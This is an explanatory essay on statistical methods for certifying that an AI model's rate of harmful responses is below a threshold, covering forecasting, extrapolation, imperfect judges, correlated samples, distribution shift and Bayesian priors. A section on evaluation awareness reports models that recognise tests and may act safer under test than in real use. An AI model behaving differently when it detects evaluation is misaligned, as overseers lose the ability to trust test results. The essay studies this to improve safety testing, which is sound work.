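In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures at deployment scale from a small evaluation. They use each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the probability that a random response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Even if an evaluation of 1,000 prompts produces no failures, some prompts will have higher elicitation probabilities than others, and the highest ones can help predict what 100,000 prompts might produce.

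The forecast uses *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in big samples. It is common in fields such as flood planning, where engineers need to know the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel shape, for the score

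ψ = −log(−log p)

where p is a prompt's elicitation probability. With that shape, the score exceeded by one prompt in n rises in a straight line with log n. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extend it.

A simple example shows what this implies. Suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. On the straight line, it shrinks by a third again for each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts:

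| Prompts | Forecast for the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

Small differences in the evaluation have a large effect on the forecast. If the second value were 10^−3.5 instead of 10^−4, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 6.4% instead of 1.7%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mostly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using several versions of Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 models. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sizes they tried. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have missed by a great deal. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores did worse. It also made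 the more dangerous mistake for safety more often, underestimating the worst prompt 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

To save computation, most of these tests measured the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, rather than any harmful answer. In a smaller test with sampled answers, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether any prompt would fail more than half the time. Jones and colleagues also forecast the probability of at least one failure when each prompt gets a single answer. This probability can be high even if no prompt is especially dangerous. For example, 100,000 prompts that each fail once in 100,000 tries have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure.

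The method assumes that the evaluation prompts come from the same distribution as users' prompts, and that the ten highest scores already show the shape of the tail. A failure with a separate cause can violate the second assumption even if the first holds. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 is of a type on which a model always fails. An evaluation of 1,000 prompts would miss that type 98% of the time, and the other prompts' scores would not reveal it. Among 100,000 prompts from users, it would appear at least once about 86% of the time.

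Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts only up to a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, because checking a forecast requires running the larger test too. They hope developers can extrapolate to billions of prompts, which is only a little farther on a logarithmic graph. That may work, but it is the kind of extrapolation Butler and Finelli warned about, since nobody can check whether the line stays straight at that scale. Jones and colleagues don't give error bounds for their forecasts, and they list uncertainty estimates among the improvements still to be made.

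### Amplify, Locate, Estimate

A different kind of extrapolation keeps the prompt fixed and changes the model. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) studied whether safety training had made a failure rarer. In their main example, they trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to write code that compares secret passwords without leaking information through timing. The model fails when it writes an ordinary comparison instead. Neither the original nor the trained model typically fails in 2,000 attempts, so a test of that size can't show whether training helped. Counting failures directly settled the question, but took a few hundred thousand attempts.

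The method treats the difference between the two models as a dial. At −1 the dial gives the trained model, at 0 the original one, and at higher settings altered models in which the failure is increasingly common. It has three steps:

1. *Amplify*: generate responses at a range of higher settings.
2. *Locate*: choose one setting where failures should be common but not yet close to 100%. A measure of how far the responses have moved from the original model's guides this choice, so nobody has to label them.
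3. *Estimate*: label about 1,000 new responses at the chosen setting, and extrapolate from there back to 0 and −1.

The extrapolation assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate changes in a straight line as the dial turns. If the chosen setting is a*, the failure rate there is p*, and the slope of the line is s, the estimate at setting b is

p̂(b) = p* × exp((b − a*) × s)

Reichherzer and colleagues prove that the slope can be found from one setting of the dial, although this would normally take several. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing responses, so its slope depends on how each of those probabilities changes with the dial. That change can be calculated for every response from the models' token probabilities, and its average over the failing responses estimates s.

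In the password example, 124 of 1,024 responses failed at setting 4.5, a rate of 12%. Suppose the slope is such that each step down divides the rate by five. The trained model is 5.5 steps away, so its estimated rate would be 12%/5^5.5, or about 0.0017%. If each step divided the rate by four instead, the estimate would be more than three times as high, so a modest error in the slope matters over this distance.

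Reichherzer and colleagues compared the method with direct counts for 41 combinations of task and model. The estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count for 37 of them, at rates as low as a few in 100,000. The researchers also applied importance sampling to the same labelled responses. Both methods worked well for short pieces of code, where the failure takes one form, but their estimates sometimes differed greatly for longer functions, which can fail in several ways. The table shows five of the twelve results. Its second column gives the share of failures in the direct count that also appeared among the altered model's responses.

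| True rate, by direct count | Failures also seen in the altered model | Extrapolation, as a multiple of the count | Importance sampling, as a multiple of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012% | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0.010% | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 0.008% | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 0.39% | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 0.72% | 100% | 1.21 | 0.94 |

Importance sampling gave an estimate nearly 80 times too low in one case and 11 times too high in another, the same pattern as in the example with response C. It was accurate when the altered model produced nearly all of the original model's failures. But an evaluator can't know what share of those failures the altered model produces without the direct count she is trying to avoid.

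Extrapolation avoided the largest errors, but it still underestimated the rate of the rarest failure by a factor of eight. It can also overlook failures that the dial doesn't affect. Suppose the trained model in the password example also fails in a second way, 0.01% of the time at every setting. That failure would appear in only about one in ten batches of 1,024 and would barely change the slope. The estimate would still be 0.0017%, but the true rate would be almost seven times higher.

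The method gives no estimate when more than half of the labelled responses fail, when fewer than two fail, or when the slope has the wrong sign. The 41 results exclude one further pair of models for which it gave no estimate. These rules catch some bad extrapolations, but they can't detect a line that bends at rates below the measured ones. All the experiments used one base model, fixed prompts and short coding tasks with automatic checks, so the result may not carry over to harmful conversation, where failures take many more forms.

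### What the savings can be used for

The 10- to 20-fold saving from importance sampling, and the much larger one from extrapolation, apply to estimating a rate. An evaluator who needs a valid bound can use importance sampling to show that a rate is too high, but it generally won't help her show that it is low enough.

In the example with responses A and B, the weighted harms can't be negative, so the betting method gives a valid lower bound. If the evaluator decides beforehand to risk 30% of her wealth on each response, she can conclude from her 100 responses, with 95% confidence, that the unsafe rate is at least 7.5 in a million, so she can reject the model at a threshold of one in a million. With ordinary sampling, she would need hundreds of thousands of responses to see a few failures. The bound remains valid even if the altered model rarely produces some kinds of failure.

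The main difficulty in setting an upper bound comes from kinds of failure that the altered model never produces. Suppose the evaluator draws half of her responses from the original model and half from the altered one. Such a failure then appears in her sample half as often as in ordinary use. Ruling out a rate of one in a million therefore takes about six million responses, twice as many as sampling only from the original model.

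If she assumed that the altered model makes every harmful response at least 100 times as common, no weight could exceed 0.01, and she might certify the same threshold with as few as 30,000 responses. But she would have to justify that assumption from knowledge of how the altered model works, because her sample shows the weights only of the responses it contains.

Extrapolation gives no comparable upper or lower bound. Reichherzer and colleagues report 95% intervals for their coding results, but warn that these "cannot cover failure forms absent from a batch". The intervals also don't account for the possibility that the line bends.

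A developer can still use the estimates to judge whether safety training is working and whether a full test is worth running. If the estimated rate is one in 50,000, the model will almost certainly fail a test against a threshold of one in a million, and the developer can go back to training without running the test. If the estimate is one in 100 million and roughly right, the model has about a 97% chance of passing, but the evaluator still has to collect three million harmless responses.

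## When the labels or the test prompts are wrong

The evaluator in the running example certified her assistant because the judge labeled all 2,000 responses harmless, which gave an upper bound of 0.15% at 95% confidence. That calculation assumes that the judge labels every response correctly, the responses are independent, the test prompts come from the same distribution as users' prompts, and the assistant behaves the same way in tests as in use. The table shows what she can conclude from the 2,000 labels when one of these assumptions fails.

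| What is wrong | Upper bound on the unsafe rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.15% |
| The judge catches only 17.4% of harmful responses | 0.86% |
| The sample is 200 prompts with ten responses each, correlated at 0.5 | 0.82% |
| Some kinds of prompt are up to three times as common in use as in the test | 0.45% |
| The assistant can tell tests from real use | No bound |

Testing more prompts can bring the figures of 0.86%, 0.82% and 0.45% below the 0.2% threshold, but it doesn't help if the assistant can tell tests from real use.

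### Judges that make mistakes

A judge's *sensitivity*, s, is the probability that it flags a harmful response. Its *specificity*, c, is the probability that it passes a harmless one. If the true unsafe rate is p, the share of responses that the judge flags is

f = s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p)

where s × p is the share of responses that are harmful and flagged, and (1 − c) × (1 − p) is the share that are false alarms. Solving for p gives

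p = (f + c − 1)/(s + c − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models used as judges. For example, if a judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 3% of responses, the corrected unsafe rate is 0.02/0.89, or about 2.2%.

The evaluator needs only the sensitivity, s, to put an upper bound on p. False alarms can only add to the flags, so f is at least s × p, and p is at most f/s whatever the specificity. Her 2,000 clean results put an upper bound of 0.15% on f, and dividing this by s gives the upper bound on p.

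*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four automatic judges with the majority vote of three human annotators on 596 responses to harmful requests. The table applies the judges' sensitivities to the running example.

| Judge | Harmful responses caught | Upper bound after 2,000 clean results | Clean results needed to certify 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 0.15% | 1,540 |
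| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.8% | 0.23% | 2,310 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 0.86% | 8,610 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.9% | 2.5% | 25,400 |

The HarmBench classifier was trained specifically to label harmful responses. The others are small general-purpose models that Gao prompted to act as judges, without tuning the prompts, so larger models with better instructions would probably catch more.

High sensitivity can come with more false alarms. Gao's figures imply that the HarmBench classifier flagged about 16% of the harmless responses. The rate would probably be lower on everyday prompts, but even a 1% rate would produce about 20 flags in 2,000 harmless responses, and the evaluator can't allow any. She can have people check every flagged response. If they judge correctly, this removes the false alarms and leaves the sensitivity unchanged.

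With no flags, a sensitivity of 17.4% and a specificity of 99%, the full correction gives an impossible unsafe rate of −6%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the correction to count similar comments in reviews of scientific papers, replaces negative estimates with zero. This is reasonable for an estimate, but it doesn't show that the true rate is zero. In the running example, a negative result would suggest that the 99% specificity is wrong, since a judge with a 1% false-alarm rate has about a two-in-a-billion chance of passing 2,000 harmless responses in a row.

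A judge's *precision*, the share of its flags that are correct, is a poor guide here because it depends on how common harm is. The Qwen2.5-7B judge had a precision of 94% on Gao's data, where about 45% of the responses were harmful. If its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same and only 0.2% of responses were harmful, fewer than 4% of its flags would be correct.

### Uncertainty about the judge

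The evaluator can only estimate a judge's sensitivity from a sample. Gao's figure of 17.4% corresponds to flagging 47 of about 270 harmful responses, which shows with 97.5% confidence that the true sensitivity is at least 13.1%. The 2,000 clean results show with 97.5% confidence that the flag rate is at most 0.184%. The probability that either bound is wrong is at most 5%, so the evaluator can be 95% confident that the unsafe rate is at most 0.184%/0.131, or 1.4%. Treating the sensitivity as exactly 17.4% gave a bound of 0.86%.

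With the same equal split of the 5%, she could certify her assistant only by showing that the judge catches at least 92% of harmful responses. She would have to test the judge on at least 46 known harmful responses, and it would have to catch all of them.

If the judge flags some responses, the evaluator can use an interval from Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They use the Rogan–Gladen correction and calculate its variance as

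[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − p)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + p² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²

where n is the number of responses that only the judge labels, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful responses that people label to check it. The three terms in the square brackets allow for sampling error in the flag rate, the specificity and the sensitivity. Lee and colleagues also add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each check of the judge, so that a judge with a perfect record on a small sample still gets a margin of error.

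In their simulations, the judge correctly labelled 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. With 1,000 judged answers and 200 human labels, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Intervals not corrected for the judge's errors almost never contained it, except at a few values of the true accuracy where the errors roughly cancelled.

For rare harm, the specificity term is usually the largest, because (1 − p)² is close to 1 while p² is tiny. If a judge's specificity is 99%, checking it on 1,000 harmless responses leaves a standard error of 0.31 percentage points, which is larger than the 0.2% threshold. Dividing by (s + c − 1)² increases the error further for a weak judge. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction becomes unstable when s + c − 1 is small. For the Qwen2.5-7B judge, s + c − 1 is about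 0.165, so the correction multiplies any error in the flag rate by about six.

An evaluator who has to pay for human labels anyway might do better to have people label the assistant's responses directly. Lee and colleagues work out when the judge is worth using, assuming it can label unlimited responses for free. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 99.8% for the judge to beat direct labelling at an unsafe rate of 0.2%. At a rate of 50%, about 85% is enough. They tested seven judges on people's preferences between chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough, whatever the rate. One of the seven was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) designs tests that limit the false-pass rate even with an imperfect judge, and it also finds that these tests beat direct labelling only when the judge is very accurate.

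Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, make better use of a few human labels by estimating the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, allowing only error rates that the human labels make plausible. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or about 30% when they also grouped responses by the judge's confidence. The method reduces variance but introduces some bias, so it is better suited to estimating a rate than to certifying one.

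No correction can help if the judge might catch nothing. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic check flagged none of 100 conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the language model behind the check produced notes describing a suspected bug in 125. But the check did not use those notes, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. Without evidence that the check's sensitivity is above zero, f/s gives no upper bound, however many conversations pass.

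Even a well-measured sensitivity may not apply to the assistant being tested. A very safe assistant produces few harmful responses, so the evaluator has to check the judge on harmful responses from other models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges validated on one model's outputs become less accurate on another's. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), which corrected results for 300 items using a separate set of 288 labelled ones, points out that a larger labelled set would narrow the interval, but the correction would still rely on the judge being equally accurate on both sets.

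### Correlated samples

Asking the same judge to rate a response several times also adds little information, because its mistakes tend to repeat. In one set of experiments in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

The same is true of an assistant that answers the same prompt several times. If each prompt gets m responses and the correlation between responses to the same prompt is ρ, the *design effect* is

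1 + (m − 1)ρ

The *effective sample size* is the number of responses divided by the design effect. For rare failures, a correlation of 0.5 between responses to the same prompt means that if one is harmful, another has roughly a 50% chance of being harmful too.

Suppose the evaluator's 2,000 responses came from 200 prompts, each sampled ten times, with a correlation of 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the sample is equivalent to about 364 independent responses, and the upper bound rises to 0.82%. This bound is slightly cautious, since the exact bound would be between about 0.27% and 0.75%, depending on how failures are spread across prompts.

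More responses to the same prompts would hardly help, because the effective sample size can't exceed the number of prompts divided by ρ, which is 400 here. To certify a threshold of 0.2% with ten responses per prompt, she would need about 824 prompts and 8,240 responses. With one response per prompt, 1,497 prompts would be enough.

The evaluator can't estimate ρ from a sample with no failures. The usual remedy in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) is a standard error that allows for correlation within groups of related questions, but this is also zero when every response is harmless. For small test sets with grouped questions, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that only a Bayesian model of the groups gave reliable intervals at every sample size tested. The evaluator can avoid estimating ρ by counting prompts instead of responses. If none of 200 independent prompts produces an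 unsafe response in ten tries, she can be 95% confident that at most 1.5% of all prompts would. The same bound applies to the unsafe rate per response, which can't be higher than the share of prompts that fail.

A published result can be hard to interpret if it counts failed prompts but not failed responses. Kaur discusses a developer's report that 4 of 328 prompts failed, with five responses sampled per prompt. The 95% interval for the share of prompts that fail is 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive responses, and the report doesn't give the number of failed responses. If a prompt counted as failed after a single bad response, that number could be from 4 to 20 out of 1,640, or 0.24% to 1.2%.

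### Prompts that differ from those in use

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations tested and those met in use. Let r(x) be the probability that the assistant's response to prompt x is unsafe, D(x) the frequency of that prompt in the test distribution, and D′(x) its frequency in use. Suppose no prompt is more than w times as common in use as in testing. Then

unsafe rate in use = Σₓ D′(x) r(x) = Σₓ [D′(x)/D(x)] × D(x) r(x) ≤ w × Σₓ D(x) r(x)

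The last sum is the unsafe rate on the test distribution, so the rate in use is at most w times the tested rate. It reaches that limit when all the failures are on prompts that became w times as common. The evaluator's bound of 0.15%, multiplied by w, stays below the 0.2% threshold if w is no more than about 1.33.

She will rarely know w, because most long prompts are unique and she can't compare their individual frequencies. She could group them into kinds, such as questions about medicines, and compare how common each kind is. The inequality then holds only if the unsafe rate within each kind stays the same. If testers asked mostly about side effects and users ask mostly about overdoses, the share of medical questions could stay the same while the unsafe rate rose.

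The future distribution also depends on what users do after release. If someone finds a prompt that reliably produces a harmful response and posts it online, the prompt's frequency could rise from one in a billion to one in 10,000, which would make w at least 100,000.

A kind of prompt that occurs in use but never in testing makes w infinite. If such prompts make up a share ε of use and the rest match the test, the best guaranteed upper bound is (1 − ε) × 0.15% + ε, because the assistant might fail on every one of them. The evaluator's bound would exceed 0.2% if such prompts made up more than about one in 2,000.

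Kotte, whose systems could withhold low-confidence answers, also measured how often a guarantee fails after a shift. When Kotte set the confidence cut-off on one dataset and applied it to another, the average error of the delivered answers exceeded the 10% limit in 14 of 16 cases. In a milder test, where the calibration data came from earlier in the same dataset, 15 of 25 configurations exceeded their limits.

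Adjusting the cut-off after each answer reduced the 15 violations in the milder test to one. It did not help when the dataset changed. Average errors on the new datasets were 40% to 84%, so the system would have had to withhold a large share of its answers to comply. A stricter monitor exceeded the limit in none of the 16 cases because it withheld every answer it couldn't certify, but it needed feedback on whether each withheld answer would have been correct. Kotte proves that no method that delivers any answers and gets feedback only on those can guarantee the limit under arbitrary shifts.

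Several of these problems can occur together, and their effects roughly multiply. With the 17.4% judge and the 200 repeated prompts, the evaluator's upper bound would be about 4.7%. If w were also 3, the bound would be about 14%.

### Assistants that recognise tests

An assistant might also behave differently in use because something in its input reveals whether it is being tested. Researchers call the ability to tell the difference *evaluation awareness*. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that behavioural tests can't settle whether an assistant is safe under three assumptions:

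- The evaluator observes behaviour only in a finite set of situations.
- An assistant's behaviour may depend on clues about whether it is being tested.
- At least two possible assistants behave identically in every tested situation but differently in some others.

Under these assumptions, no test that uses only the tested situations can distinguish the two assistants, because any given set of results is equally likely from either one. This is true whether the test collects 2,000 harmless responses or two million.

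The conclusion follows almost immediately from the third assumption. The theorem doesn't show that any real assistant behaves this way. Santos-Grueiro presents it as a conditional result and says that tests can still find failures and limit the risk in the situations they cover. The theorem also doesn't require an intention to deceive, so an assistant that had merely learned to rely on some feature of test prompts would be just as hard to detect.

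In a simulation of this problem, two agents cross a grid with deadly lava tiles. Every test layout has blue guardrails, but only half of the deployment layouts do. One agent always avoids the lava, while the other takes risky shortcuts when there are few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs each, the careful agent failed 0.009% of the time and the other 0.008%. In deployment, the careful agent failed 0.024% of the time and the other 48%.

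Santos-Grueiro also proves that the less an assistant's input reveals about whether it is being tested, the less its behaviour can differ between tests and use. If the input reveals nothing, there can be no difference. But very little information can be enough for harm in use to exceed a strict threshold. Suppose 98% of real conversations look exactly like tests and the other 2% contain something that never appears in tests. Given equal numbers of tests and real conversations, an assistant could tell which was which only 51% of the time, barely better than guessing. It could still be harmless in every test and harmful in 2% of real conversations, ten times the 0.2% threshold.

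Current models do much better than 51%. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. It measured the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, where 50% is chance. This ranged from 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.6. Each company's newer models did better than its older ones. Developers have since released stronger models, which can probably tell tests from real use more reliably.

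These figures measure what models can do when asked, which may be more than they do unprompted. They also depend on the models answering honestly, which Li and colleagues did not test. Other researchers count how often models mention, unprompted, that they are being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that this was extremely rare in its tests, but treats the count as a lower bound because a model can notice a test without mentioning it. Signals inside a model can reveal more. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on its Claude Mythos Preview model, such signals suggested that the model suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests.

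The evidence is mixed on how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they did otherwise. But in an experiment that Großmann cites, models trained on texts describing evaluation procedures refused more harmful requests on safety benchmarks, which suggests that recognising a test can make a model look safer than it is.

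At least one outside evaluator has withheld a verdict because of this problem. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, for which the company asked Apollo Research to look for misaligned behaviour. Apollo found no egregious cases in preliminary testing, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo didn't think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

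### Replies to the problem

Developers can also test a model with real conversations. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* describes how the company takes recent conversations, removes the older model's response and has the new model write another. The company uses these responses to estimate how often each kind of bad behaviour will occur in use, then checks the estimates against real conversations after release. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, models judged these replays to be tests about as often as they judged real conversations to be tests.

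*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release* reports on an OpenAI study of GPT-5.4 that looked at behaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release. Replays predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately challenging prompts. This helps in deciding what to fix, but predicting a direction is much easier than showing that a rate is below 0.2%. The replays also come from people using an older model, and a more capable model may attract different requests.

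Outside evaluators usually can't see private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) investigates whether conversations that users have made public could replace them. Public conversations may differ from private ones, in which case w would again be unknown.

The evaluator can also monitor the assistant after release. If she labels 2,000 randomly chosen responses from a day's real use and finds no harm, the 0.15% bound applies to that day's use, and there is no separate test for the assistant to detect. But she can measure harm only after it has happened. An assistant with an unsafe rate of 0.3% and a million responses a day would give about 3,000 harmful ones on its first day. Releasing it to 1% of users would reduce that to about 30 and still provide 10,000 responses to sample from. Her estimate would still depend on the judge's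 accuracy, and the next day's prompts could be different. Großmann cites evidence that monitoring AI agents becomes less reliable when they have information about it.

Researchers with access to a model's internals can try to suppress its recognition of tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. Adjusting the model's internal activity during a test made it behave as it did with real users. When Anthropic suppressed one internal signal of test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, misaligned behaviour increased moderately, according to the passage that Ivanov quotes, so the ordinary tests had probably made the model look somewhat better than it was.

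The theorem doesn't rule out this kind of evidence, because it covers only tests of behaviour. But if suppressing a signal changes nothing, the researchers may have chosen the wrong signal. Suppression may also affect behaviour in ways unrelated to recognising tests. If 2,000 responses from the altered model were all harmless, the bound of 0.15% would apply to that model, not the one people use.

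## What a confidence level says about the model that passed

Suppose the judge is accurate, the prompts match real use and the assistant doesn't recognise tests. The evaluator then certifies her assistant with 95% confidence. This means that if she ran the test on many models that violate the threshold, at most 5% of them would pass. It doesn't mean that her assistant has a 95% chance of meeting the threshold, though many people would conclude that. The chance that a model is safe once it has passed also depends on how likely it was to be safe beforehand, which she can't learn from the 2,000 responses.

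Even specialists mix up the two probabilities. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) describes 95% confidence that software has a property as a more than 19-in-20 chance that it does. That reading is correct under some prior beliefs and badly wrong under others.

### When most of the models that pass are unsafe

Suppose developers submit 1,000 models, of which 990 have an unsafe rate just above 0.2% and 10 have a rate of 0.01%. Each takes the 2,000-prompt test and passes only if it has no failures. An unsafe model passes with probability 0.998^2000, or about 1.8%, so about 18 of them pass. A safe model passes with probability 0.9999^2000, or about 82%, so about 8 pass. Of the roughly 26 models that pass, about 69% are unsafe.

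The test worked, rejecting more than 98% of the unsafe models. But there were 99 times as many unsafe models as safe ones, so the unsafe models that passed still outnumbered the safe ones that passed. If half of the 1,000 candidates had been safe, only 2.2% of those that passed would have been unsafe.

The example is deliberately harsh because every unsafe model is barely above the threshold, where the test is weakest. If the unsafe models had rates of 0.4% instead, only about 4% of the certified models would be unsafe. But models near the threshold may be common, because a developer who trains for helpfulness under a safety constraint has a reason to accept a rate close to the threshold. With a longer test of 4,000 prompts and no failures allowed, fewer than 5% of the certified models in the original example would be unsafe.

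### Turning the test result into a probability

The evaluator can use Bayes' theorem to get a probability about one particular assistant. She multiplies her prior probability for each possible unsafe rate by how likely that rate was to produce her results, then rescales the products so they sum to 1, which gives the posterior.

The simplest choice is a uniform prior, under which every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes estimates based on this prior as common in safety work. The probability of n clean responses at rate p is (1 − p)^n, and the integral of that expression from 0 to 1 is 1/(n + 1). The posterior density is therefore

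(n + 1)(1 − p)^n

Integrating it from τ to 1 gives the probability that the model violates the threshold:

P(p > τ) = (1 − τ)^(n + 1) = 0.998^2001 ≈ 1.8%

This is almost equal to 0.998^2000, the probability that a model at the threshold passes the test. So with a uniform prior and no failures, the mistaken reading of a confidence level gives nearly the right number, which may be one reason people still read it that way.

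The evaluator can also ask how likely the next m responses are to be all safe. She averages (1 − p)^m over the posterior, which gives

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

The probability of no harmful responses in the next million is 2,001/1,002,001, or about 0.2%. So she can be about 98% sure that the assistant meets the threshold and 99.8% sure that it will do some harm in its next million responses. Both can be true because a threshold of 0.2% allows 2,000 harmful responses in a million. The average unsafe rate under her posterior is 1/2,002, or about 500 in a million.

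If m equals n, the formula gives roughly 50%, so after 2,000 clean responses she has about an even chance that the next 2,000 will also be clean. A clean record therefore supports predictions about only roughly as many future responses as it contains.

In *Validation of ultrahigh dependability for software-based systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini concluded that some critical software systems have to be so reliable that no feasible amount of failure-free testing could by itself justify enough confidence in them. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) explains that part of the confidence then has to come from something other than observed safe operation.

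Testing can verify modest reliability targets. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, gives the example of the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency, which was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. Under a uniform prior, about 3,000 demands without a failure would give a 95% probability that the software meets that target. Flight-control software has to fail less than once in a billion hours, and Butler and Finelli showed that nobody could measure a rate that low by testing.

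### How far the answer depends on the prior

Each row of the table updates a different prior with the same 2,000 harmless responses. A perfect model has an unsafe rate of exactly zero.

| Prior | Probability that p exceeds 0.2% | Probability that the next million responses are all safe |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Jeffreys | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| 1% perfect, otherwise uniform | 0.09% | 95% |
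| 1% perfect, otherwise 11 in a million | 0% | 1% |
| 1% at a rate of 0.01%, otherwise just above 0.2% | 69% | Practically 0% |

The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives extra weight to rates near 0 and 100%. Statisticians often treat both this prior and the uniform prior as expressing ignorance, yet the two priors' predictions for the next million responses differ by a factor of more than 20.

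The strangest result is in the third row, where a person who thought there was a 1% chance of perfection is 95% sure of it after 2,000 prompts. This happens because a uniform prior puts most of its weight on terrible models. The prior looks very cautious because it gives a model a 99.8% chance of violating the threshold before the test, but nearly all of that probability is on rates that 2,000 prompts would easily expose. Once the test rules those rates out, most of the remaining probability is on perfection.

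Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, warn that such a prior only looks cautious. They keep the probability of perfection and replace the uniform part with whatever single failure rate gives the worst prediction. For the next million responses, that rate is about 11 in a million. A model with this rate would get through 2,000 prompts unnoticed but almost certainly cause harm afterwards, whereas the test would have revealed a very high rate. The predicted chance of a million safe responses then falls from 95% to 1%.

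It can be reasonable to assign some probability to conventional software being perfect. Simple programs are sometimes correct, and *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) interprets the development standards for aircraft software as a way to build confidence that a program has no faults. Assigning such a probability is much harder to justify for a language model that picks its words at random. Nazeri and colleagues found harmful responses with tiny but positive probabilities even where ordinary sampling had found none. The evaluator could instead assume that her assistant may be nearly perfect, but she would then need evidence for a particular, very low rate of harm.

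### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor's beliefs are rarely detailed enough to specify a full prior. She may have reasons to think an assistant's unsafe rate is probably below 0.01%, but no opinion about how the remaining probability is spread. With *conservative Bayesian inference*, she specifies only the beliefs she can defend and reports the least favourable result across all priors consistent with them.

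Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, work this out for an assessor who gives probability θ to the failure rate being at or below some goal ε. If the test finds no failures, the worst prior puts all of θ exactly at ε and everything else just above the threshold. After n clean responses, the probability that the model complies is at least

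θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − τ)^n]

With ε = 0.01%, τ = 0.2% and n = 2,000, the results are:

| Belief before the test that p is at most 0.01% | Lowest probability after the test that p is at most 0.2% |
|---|---|
| 1% | 31% |
| 10% | 83% |
| 30% | 95% |
| 50% | 97.8% |
| 90% | 99.8% |

The first row repeats the example with 1,000 candidates. An evaluator who wants a 95% probability of compliance needs to be about 30% sure beforehand that the assistant is twenty times safer than the threshold requires.

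A belief only about whether p is below the threshold would not help here. Suppose she is 90% sure that p is at most 0.2% and has no stronger belief. The worst prior then puts 90% of the probability exactly at the threshold and 10% just above it. Those two rates produce almost identical test results, so no amount of clean testing would noticeably move her from 90%.

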